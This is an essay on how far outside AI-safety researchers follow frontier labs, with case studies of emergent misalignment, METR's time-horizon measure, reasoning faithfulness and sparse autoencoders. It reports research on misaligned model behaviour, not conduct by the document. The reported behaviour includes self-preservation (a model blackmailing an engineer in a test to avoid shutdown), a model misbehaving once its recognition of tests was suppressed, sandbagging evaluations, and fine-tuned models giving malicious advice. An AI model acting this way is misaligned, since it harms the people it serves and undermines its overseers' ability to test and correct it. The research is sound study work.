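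The review offers a small test of what happens when a lab leaves a research topic. The resignations that ended OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 had little to do with whether weak-to-strong generalisation was worth studying. After the team ended, outsiders who had only been copying OpenAI should have lost interest. Arb Research found no named successor to the team, but its list for 2025 includes two papers on weak-to-strong generalisation from outside OpenAI, as well as *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, by Florian Mai and colleagues, which still uses OpenAI's word for the problem.

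So interest didn't vanish, although three papers are too few to show whether it shrank. Some of OpenAI's grants were probably still paying for work in 2025. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, had moved to Anthropic to work on similar problems, so researchers could still expect a lab to be interested in such work.

### Citations between companies and universities

Studies of citations cover AI more broadly than safety, and the most detailed ones stop in 2022. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) tracks citations in 17,783 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. Throughout that period, every group of authors gave more than half of its citations to purely academic papers. Companies' share of citations fell until 2012 and rose from 2013, when methods that need a lot of data and computing power began to dominate.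 Company authors favoured other companies' papers more strongly than academics favoured other academics' papers.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how similar each year's company papers were to university papers from other years. University papers from around 2009 and 2014 closely resembled earlier company papers, especially on machine translation. Zhao and colleagues interpret this partly as industrial demand pulling academic research. But they also say that academics proposed the neural methods that began to replace older translation systems around 2014. Companies may have made the problem attractive to academics, who supplied the new way to solve it.

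*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences to study who paid for the research instead of where its authors worked. For 2018 to 2022, the median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. By 2021, company-funded papers were receiving more citations than their number would predict.

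Even so, the correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.133, so funding accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that part of the companies' advantage comes from tools such as PyTorch, a library Meta created for building neural networks. Thousands of researchers, working on every kind of topic, cite PyTorch because they used it.

Labs may influence outside researchers more directly by working with them on joint teams. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, which sampled about 9,250 AI papers with public code, Houssard (2025) found that purely academic teams covered a wider variety of topics than teams with company authors. Mixed teams of academics and company researchers worked on topics similar to those of purely company teams. Houssard thinks including a company author brings a team's topics into line with industry's interests.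 But companies probably look for academics who already work on topics they like, and the study didn't follow the same academics before and after they joined a mixed team.

### Emergent misalignment

The clearest case of outsiders leading the labs began by accident. Owain Evans left the University of Oxford in 2022 to start Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The group was studying what models can report about themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In January 2025 the group reported that a model trained on examples of risky choices described itself as "risk-seeking", although the examples never mentioned risk.

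The group next trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked for ratings out of 100, the model gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment. To check, the researchers asked it ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored, and it sometimes recommended dangerous or violent acts. It gave clearly malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. Jan Betley and colleagues posted the result in February 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*.

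A common cause would probably not have led everyone to this result soon anyway. Before publishing, the group described the experiment to other people and asked them to predict the outcome. Evans said in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that those people did not expect the result, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it.

None of the authors worked at a lab, but they depended on the labs. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let outsiders train its model GPT-4o further. The coding data came from Anthropic. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, note that Betley and colleagues adapted it from a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, who had studied models with hidden bad behaviour. The labs' releases made the discovery easier, although neither lab had suggested the question.

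Others took up the topic within months. In a talk on 23 April, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also occurred in reasoning models. On 13 June Turner, Soligo and colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which showed the effect in much smaller models, down to half a billion parameters. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

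Turner and Soligo did that work as fellows of the MATS training programme, and two of their three co-authors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, worked at Google DeepMind. Quanta Magazine describes the work as coming from Imperial College London. A survey that sorted papers by the first author's university would count it as outside research, even though people at a lab helped supervise it.

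Wang and colleagues, all at OpenAI, published their own study on 18 June. They credited Betley and colleagues with the discovery and used 44 of their test questions. To find out what had changed inside the model, they ran the same questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad training and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that had become more active. They selected the 1,000 most promising of about 2.1 million features and strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest was one they called the "toxic persona". Increasing it made a normal model malicious, and reducing it made a malicious model behave better.

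OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) said that Betley and colleagues' work had already inspired substantial research by others, so the topic was growing before OpenAI published on it. Outside researchers took an interest in it without needing a lab's approval, though some had mentors at a lab. Anthropic joined later in 2025 with an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during realistic training and then began to misbehave in other ways.

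Even here, the order is easy to get wrong. Evans told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI and then Anthropic had extended the work to reasoning models, although he had already covered them in a talk in April. Truthful AI also published a paper on reasoning models in June, according to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of new papers. A history based on interviews with the people involved might give the labs too much credit.

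OpenAI's study probably influenced how a University of Bonn group framed and studied emergent misalignment, but other outside researchers had discovered the phenomenon before OpenAI proposed its explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues treated that explanation as a leading account and investigated where the persona features come from. Like OpenAI, they compared models before and after training, but they used four open-weight models. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains and domination.

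### Task time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure that the labs later used. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software. They then estimated how the chance that a model would succeed at a task depended on how long the task took a person:

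P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β measures how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's horizon is one hour, it will usually complete a ten-minute task and usually fail at a ten-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

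Outsiders used the result at once, slightly before a lab adopted the measure. On 3 April the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on the result in the forecasts behind its scenario *AI 2027*. In May, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford asked whether a constant chance of failing in each minute of work could explain models' failures on long tasks. METR had measured OpenAI's o3 before its release in April, using access that OpenAI provided. In August OpenAI included METR's estimate for GPT-5 in the model's safety documentation.

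METR was independent of the labs but had ties to them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and the organisation began as a project within Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The idea also had a predecessor at OpenAI, where Richard Ngo proposed in 2023 describing AI systems by how long a human expert would need to match them. METR turned that kind of idea into a measurement and produced the data, which let other people use it.

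### Whether written reasoning is faithful

A model's written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. University researchers studied faithfulness early, but in a technique that a lab had made popular. In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, of Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI, discussed what faithfulness should mean for any explanation of a language model. In January 2022 researchers at Google showed that models solve more problems when prompted to write out their reasoning. That May, Xi Ye and Greg Durrett of the University of Texas at Austin reported that models' explanations could contradict the facts the models were given and fail to support their answers.

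The best-known experiment came a year later, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Turpin was at New York University, but two of his three co-authors, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, were affiliated with both the university and Anthropic. In July 2023 Anthropic published its own study, in which researchers cut models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it to see whether the answers changed.

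Much of the later work followed OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Both models reason at length before answering, and R1 let anyone read the reasoning in full. University researchers raised the question first, and a lab took it up well before the topic grew. But it would be wrong to credit the growth to Anthropic's paper, because the labs gave everybody an urgent reason to study the topic when they began selling models that depend on written reasoning.

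These histories show that outsiders can lead, but not how often they do. People remember emergent misalignment partly because OpenAI and Anthropic took it up. Nobody has a list of the outside discoveries that the labs ignored or the lab papers that outsiders ignored.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start with lab releases that outsiders did not expect, and compare what outsiders chose to work on before and after each one. Suppose outsiders start 1,000 projects every six months. Before a lab releases a tool for topic A, 40 of the projects are on A and 40 are on B, a similar topic for which no lab has released anything. Six months later, 90 are on A and 60 are on B. Topic A has gained 50 projects, but B gained 20 without a release, so the best estimate is that the release added 30 to A. If the total is still 1,000, those 30 projects replaced work on other topics,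 and the study should report which topics shrank.

Grant and fellowship applications are a better record of what outside researchers choose to study than papers are, because they are written before the work begins and include projects that nobody funded. Coefficient Giving or MATS could sort its past applications by topic and publish the monthly totals without naming any applicants.

Release timing is a harder problem because labs may release tools when interest is already growing, as Google DeepMind said it did with its second Gemma Scope. The comparison is fair only if A and B were growing at the same rate beforehand. Publication delays would provide another check. If Google DeepMind finishes a paper in January and an embargo holds it back until July, a common cause should bring outsiders to the topic around January, whereas the lab's publication can affect them only from July. Word may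 leak before July, so the analysis should treat researchers with close friends at the lab as a separate group. The lab would also have to say when it finished the work.

Comparing different kinds of release would help to separate the mechanisms. If nearly all the extra projects use the lab's new tool, people probably chose the topic because the tool was available. If many study the topic by other means, the lab's interest or arguments probably mattered more.

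A fellowship programme could test whether a lab's name alone has an effect by giving applicants a list of ten research problems and asking which one they would choose. One problem would be a question that both a lab and a university group had published, such as what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Half of the applicants, chosen at random, would see the lab's name beside it, and the other half would see the university's. If 20 per cent of those who saw the lab's name chose the problem, compared with 10 per cent of the others, the lab's name would have doubled its appeal. About 200 applicants in each group would be enough to detect a difference of that size four times out of five.

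Such a result could still reflect researchers' hopes of a job at the lab as well as deference to its judgement. To separate the two, another group could see the lab's name along with a true statement that the lab was not hiring or funding anyone for that work. If the name had the same effect on this group, career incentives would be a less likely explanation.

The same methods could test whether labs follow outsiders, starting with surprises such as emergent misalignment. Zhao and colleagues compared the text of each company paper with every university paper from a later year and recorded how similar the closest tenth were. Reversing the roles would show whether company papers come to resemble earlier university papers. For AI safety, the comparison should use months instead of years and the same number of papers from each side, since a larger collection is more likely to contain a close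 match. This comparison would still miss projects that labs start because of outside work but never publish.

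## What does the history of sparse autoencoder research show?

Nobody has measured how much labs' choices change outsiders' choices, but the history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offers some evidence. Outsiders helped invent the method, three labs applied it to large models, and many more outsiders then took it up. In March 2025 Google DeepMind said it was turning to other work and explained why, so we can see what everyone else did next.

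### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the model has more concepts than neurons. Each concept would then be represented by a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the directions would overlap. An SAE is meant to find these directions. Its *encoder* computes the strength of each feature, and its *decoder* rebuilds the activity by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results.

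Suppose a tiny model has only two neurons, and an SAE has three features: law, with the direction (1, 0), sport, with (0, 1), and players' contracts, with (0.6, 0.8). The model reads a sentence about a footballer's contract, and its activity is (3.2, 3.9). The encoder works out how well this matches each direction and sets any match below 4.5 to zero:

| Feature | Match | Strength |
|---|---|---|
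| Law | 1 × 3.2 + 0 × 3.9 = 3.2 | 0 |
| Sport | 0 × 3.2 + 1 × 3.9 = 3.9 | 0 |
| Players' contracts | 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 5.04 | 5.04 |

The decoder rebuilds the activity as 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.02, 4.03), which is close to the original.

The squared error here is about 0.05. Training tries to minimise this error plus a penalty, λ, for each active feature, so if λ is 0.5, the total is 0.55. The law and sport features together could rebuild the activity exactly, but their total would be 1.0, so the SAE does better with the single feature. If λ is 0.03, the total is 0.08 for the single feature and 0.06 for the pair, so the SAE does better with the pair.

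Whether the SAE treats players' contracts as one concept or as law plus sport therefore depends on a number the researcher chose. The choice also affects later searches, because when only the contracts feature is active, someone who uses the law feature to find legal text will miss the sentence. Researchers call this problem *absorption*.

Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some that turn 2,304 numbers from a small Gemma model into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Nobody knows which concepts the model really uses, so researchers can't compare the features with them directly. Instead, they check how accurately the SAE rebuilds the model's activity and whether people or other language models can describe its features. They can also *steer* the model by turning a feature up. If the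 feature stands for baseball, the model should start writing about baseball.

### From a forum post to GPT-4

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trace the idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to neuroscientists who used it in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used toy models to show how superposition could arise. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the start-up Conjecture proposed on the AI Alignment Forum that SAEs could undo superposition. Papers such as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) still cite their post.

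Two teams then tried the method on small language models. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and three other outside researchers published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A few weeks later, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. The papers came out too close together for either team to have got the idea from the other's finished paper. By May 2024, Cunningham was a co-author of Anthropic's next big paper on SAEs.

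In early 2024 Google DeepMind published a progress update, which it said was inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates. The team's main goals were to study how SAEs work and to scale them to larger models. The team followed Anthropic in its choice of topic but tested Anthropic's advice. One Anthropic technique for dealing with features that never become active did worse than the older technique until the team modified it. The team adopted only one of the improvements Anthropic had listed in February.

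All three labs soon trained SAEs on large models. In May 2024 Anthropic found features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling. It briefly let the public talk to a version with a Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge. In June OpenAI described SAEs it had trained on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope that summer. Outsiders could not have done the work on Claude or GPT-4 because the weights of those models are not public.

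The best available count of what followed comes from Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Grouping the survey's topics gives these totals:

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE designs | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for working with features | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
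| Uses and findings | 0 | 9 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these figures are not a growth curve. They selected the studies for a critical review, and they count a 2024 preprint under 2025 if a conference published it that year. They also don't separate lab papers from outside papers. The total number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so SAE research would probably have grown even if its share of safety papers had stayed the same.

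A search of the database Scopus for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" also shows rapid growth, from 3 publications in 2022 to 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). But the search covers a wider subject than SAEs and misses papers that don't use the phrase, so it is weak evidence about SAE research.

### Doubts in 2024

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, criticised Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper on the day it came out. Two weeks earlier, Casper had listed ten things the paper might achieve. Casper judged that it achieved the three easiest, including a demonstration with features relevant to safety, but not the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour as effectively as existing methods.

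Casper called the experiments brilliant but objected that Anthropic had chosen striking examples and had not shown that SAEs were more useful than simpler methods. Casper had also begun to wonder whether the work was partly "safety washing", or research that mainly makes a company look responsible. One reader replied that outsiders could run the missing comparisons, but only a lab could test the method on a model as large as Claude. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody runs the comparisons.

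In August a Stanford researcher, who later helped create one of the main tests of SAEs, called the rush towards them premature and argued that they had no record of success that would justify neglecting the alternatives. This was a fair description of the evidence, since the case for SAEs in 2024 rested on an attractive theory, some vivid examples and the fact that they worked on large models at all.

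### How SAEs compared with simpler methods

Four sets of results appeared between January and March 2025. The first, AxBench, came from Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, and tested steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) explains that a model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and the researchers try to make it include a concept, such as baseball, in its answer. GPT-4o then rates the answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept.

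AxBench combines the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a low rating on any of them pulls the score down, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. A method therefore gains nothing by making the model repeat "baseball" in gibberish. Several simple methods beat SAEs, and asking for baseball in the prompt beat every other method. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting is a little unfair because developers train models to follow instructions, but it is the comparison that matters to most users.

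Heap and colleagues, at the University of Bristol, tested whether the usual SAE scores could distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. They trained SAEs on both and had a language model describe some of the features. Then they checked whether the language model, in a separate prompt, could use each description to recognise the words that activated the feature. In many cases the SAEs for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained models.

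SAEs may still find something real. In the random models, features tended to respond to only one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts. Anthropic had run a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023, and the scores did distinguish trained from random. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in small models than in larger ones. They concluded that a high score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

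In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs as a basis for probes. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in a model's internal activity, while their SAE probes used 16 or 128 features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and tested it on another. They did this first without SAE probes, then with SAE probes added to the methods they could pick from. The difference in performance showed how much a researcher would gain by having SAEs available.

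The gain from SAE probes was about zero, including when there were few examples, one answer was much rarer than the other, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. Kantamneni and Engels, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, recall that promising results kept disappearing when they worked harder on the ordinary probes used for comparison. For example, SAE probes that combined information from every word in a text beat ordinary probes on 19.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.2 per cent for a simpler version. When the ordinary probes could also use every word, that figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

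One reader objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test, because the study used the same layer of the model for every task and some tasks may depend on more concepts than the SAE probes could use. The reply was that the results matter little for people who only want SAEs to discover features nobody was looking for, but are bad news for anyone who hoped SAEs would do more.

The fourth set came from Google DeepMind itself. In a March post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported an attempt to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with *jailbreaks*, wording designed to get past a model's safeguards. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. They expected SAE probes to do better on this unfamiliar data because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less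 likely to rely on accidental patterns.

The linear probe instead did better than the SAE probes on unfamiliar data. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. SAE probes with at least five features were nearly perfect on the familiar data but did worse on the unfamiliar data.

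SAEs did help the team in one way, by revealing a flaw in its data. A feature that responded to question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. The team fixed the data before comparing the probes, which also stopped the linear probe from learning the same accidental pattern. The comparison was therefore somewhat harsh on SAEs, although Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that simpler methods could find such problems too.

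### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues abandoned SAEs on the basis of more than one experiment. They cited the steering and probing results from other groups, poor results on making models forget knowledge, and known defects such as absorption. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform other methods. They speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs".

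The team said it would turn to other subjects, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models that reason at length. It still thought SAEs were useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and it encouraged others to study their limits or make them more efficient. Its doubts had developed gradually. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had assessed the evidence in a public talk in December 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024).

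Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the probing experiments tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts, which might be false even if an SAE had identified every concept perfectly. Marks also argued that when a method that involves no interpretation wins, the task didn't need interpretability, which is equally bad news for SAEs and other interpretability techniques. The team's side answered that a large gap between SAEs and linear probes suggested that SAEs were failing to find the right concepts.

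Marks had a different use for SAEs in mind. If all the nurses in a training set are women and all the professors are men, a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies may learn to rely on gender, and no example in the data separates gender from profession. With an SAE, a person can look for the features that concern gender and remove them. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. But deleting a few words can't remove, say, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

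The two sides disagreed less than the headline suggested. Marks accepted that people who had expected SAEs to give a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking should change their minds. Google DeepMind accepted that SAEs could help researchers discover things. The remaining question was how much time the field should spend on SAEs for that purpose.

By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had a broader agenda, set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models. It advised researchers to start from a goal that matters for the safety of very capable AI, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. It also admitted making "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with few features and learned little about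 whether they were useful.

Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers there found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite years of work on finding clean directions for concepts.

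Google DeepMind tried to set the agenda by openly asking researchers in industry and academia to join it in this approach. But the agenda came partly from other people, and the team thanked a long list of researchers, including Casper, for making the same points earlier. The team also admitted that it found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on full reverse-engineering.

Some outsiders resisted the pragmatic view. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, by a writer who had been encountering that view more often, objects that judging interpretability against simple methods rewards whatever wins the comparison, even if it explains nothing. This risk is real, because a method that would take ten years to become useful will lose most of its early comparisons. Google DeepMind agreed that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work, but thought too many researchers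 already preferred it.

### What outsiders did next

Outside researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after Google DeepMind moved away from them in March 2025. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey includes 66 studies from the first nine and a half months of 2026, more than from the whole of 2025. Some of the 2026 studies probably began before DeepMind's move, but the newest are unlikely to have. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) calls SAEs and related methods the central techniques of mechanistic interpretability. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (November 2026) uses SAEs to control models, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) uses them to study how models change during training.

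The kind of work did change. New designs fell from 28 per cent of the surveyed studies in 2024 to 15 per cent in 2026, while studies of speech and images rose from none to 11. SAEs have also spread to research on proteins and medical scans, where researchers have little reason to follow the work of a safety team at Google. Google DeepMind had recommended fewer new designs, but new designs also usually become less common as a method matures and people start to use it.

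Outsiders also continued to test SAEs, with mixed results. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, revisited AxBench and argued that SAEs had done badly partly because their features were poorly labeled. To relabel the features, they looked for ones that were active on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had tagged with a given topic, such as "baseball". With the new labels, SAEs performed nearly as well as a standard form of fine-tuning but still did worse than prompting.

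Their test was easier in one respect, because they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags and chose the steering strength separately for each. They showed that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that it will have one for whatever concept a user needs.

Korznikov and colleagues were more negative. They created artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, so that for once there was an answer key. Three of the four SAE designs they tested found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. On real models, SAEs with parts fixed at or near random values did almost as well as fully trained ones:

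| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing what the model knows | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Other outsiders have looked for replacements, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes one that also builds on sparse coding. A survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues recommends that people start with an ordinary probe if they know what they are looking for, and use SAEs if they want a large set of features for exploring many questions. This advice is close to what Google DeepMind had concluded, but it is based on a comparison of published results, including many that appeared after DeepMind reached its conclusion.

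Outsiders' continued work on SAEs is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because they could still have been following a lab. Labs other than Google DeepMind still used SAEs or close relatives. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment in June 2025 relied on an SAE, and Anthropic had moved to transcoders. Google DeepMind itself released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as its pragmatic agenda.

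And because Google DeepMind gave detailed reasons for its change, even an exodus of outsiders would not have been clear evidence of copying.

### Did the labs cause the rush?

The labs did not give outsiders the original idea. Both 2023 teams were trying to deal with neurons that respond to several concepts, a problem that anyone who studied language models would meet. This problem was a common cause of both teams' work, although Anthropic's work in 2022 had helped to explain it. Labs also took up outside ideas. Sharkey and colleagues' proposal came before *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Anthropic later published with Cunningham.

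The labs probably had a large effect on how popular SAEs became in 2024. Hendrycks's remark about Anthropic's leadership and grantmakers, quoted earlier, is the strongest version of this claim. It comes from *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an article in the magazine AI Frontiers about mechanistic interpretability in general, including SAEs.

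Their article gives good reasons to doubt the field's record but almost no evidence about why people joined it. It also suggests another explanation, that mechanistic interpretability attracts mathematically minded people who like tidy theories. Such people might have chosen it whatever Anthropic thought. Hendrycks also favours a rival approach, representation engineering, which would benefit if interest moved elsewhere.

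A comment on an online forum in early 2025 shows more clearly how deference works. Someone had heard about Heap and colleagues' result and asked how seriously to take it. The commenter guessed that half of mechanistic interpretability was about SAEs, and wrote that "it seems unlikely to me that so many talented people went astray". The number of researchers working on SAEs would be good evidence for the method only if most of them had assessed it independently instead of following Anthropic or their colleagues.

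The commenter was an outsider to the field who wanted other opinions, and the replies were better than the original argument. People explained that the random models had scored so well because features tied to a single word are the easiest to describe. Popularity mattered most to the commenter, who couldn't examine the evidence as the people replying had. A student choosing a first project is often in the same position.

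The rush to SAEs may have been an information cascade. Unlike the people in the simple model, SAE researchers could read each other's results, and many had their own reasons to be interested. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper was real evidence that the method worked on a large model, so someone who took up SAEs after reading it wasn't necessarily copying. But researchers rushed in before anyone had carefully compared SAEs with simpler methods, and in a cascade we would expect interest to grow faster than the evidence. Without knowing what people privately thought in 2024, we can't say how many of them were deferring to others.

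Zollman warned that everyone might drop a promising method after the same bad news, which clearly did not happen here. The Stanford researcher who had called the rush premature later said that people gave critical results little weight until influential insiders also expressed doubts, and then turned too far against the method. If that is right, researchers deferred to the labs when they abandoned the method as well as when they took it up. The dates can't show whether they did, because the main outside results and Google DeepMind's announcement came within about two months of each other.

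The free tools also influenced research critical of SAEs. Both Kantamneni et al. and Jørgensen and Hansen ran their main tests on Gemma models with SAEs from Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's release made the method's flaws easier to show, but it also meant that much of the evidence against SAEs came from one family of models. If the release led researchers who already knew what they wanted to detect to switch from ordinary probes to SAEs, they probably ended up with a worse method.

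Of the four sets of results in early 2025, outsiders produced two, Google DeepMind produced one, and the fourth was joint work. Kantamneni and Engels did their work in Nanda's group at the MATS training programme, with Nanda and Rajamanoharan among their co-authors. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, also had co-authors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A lab's influence on outsiders doesn't always favour the lab's methods. Nanda's students hoped SAEs would win, and Nanda suggested one of the checks that removed the SAEs' apparent advantage.

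If the labs had never worked on SAEs, outsiders would probably still have studied them, but in smaller numbers and on smaller models. Some of the people who spent 2024 designing better SAEs would have worked on probes, steering or something outside interpretability, so the labs set the agenda for them. The labs didn't know then whether SAEs would beat simpler methods. Outsiders could find out without a lab's resources, since the Stanford team built AxBench in a few months on a small budget.

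## What is gained when outsiders work on the labs' problems?

Outsiders probably spent more time on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 than the evidence justified. But they found the method's weaknesses fairly quickly, because so many of them were testing it on the same models. Working on the labs' problems has other benefits, although outsiders can get some of these without taking their questions from a lab.

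### Labs often see a problem first

A lab can examine a model during training. The Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic checked for misaligned behaviour at that stage. Among other faults, it found *agentic misalignment*, in which a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative, such as blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic concluded that it had to improve its safety training. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents and turned the failures into tests. Changes that improved the model's results on those tests also made it behave better in real use.

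An outsider designing such a test has to guess what goes wrong in long tasks, whereas OpenAI had records of it. So when a lab starts work on a problem, outsiders have some reason to think the problem is real and will affect the next models. Following the lab can then be rational, as in the earlier example of a better-informed leader.

Outsiders would learn more from a lab's evidence than from its choice of topic, which also reflects what the lab can sell and what its staff enjoy. If OpenAI publishes an account of what one of its models did, an outsider can draw a different conclusion from it than the lab did, perhaps that nobody should leave a model like that unattended.

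Outsiders also don't always need a lab's early view of its models. When Anthropic tried its blackmail scenario on other companies' models, DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, resorted to blackmail in 79 per cent of trials. An outsider who had thought of the scenario could have found the behaviour without a lab's help. A lab's head start is mainly in knowing its own models' faults, and it has no similar advantage in working out whether a court could hold anyone liable for them.

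### Labs can use the results

Labs use outsiders' work, most visibly for testing. They report the results in *system cards*, documents about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which looked for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic reported the institute's tests of Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cited METR's findings to support its view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on the security company Gray Swan's test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

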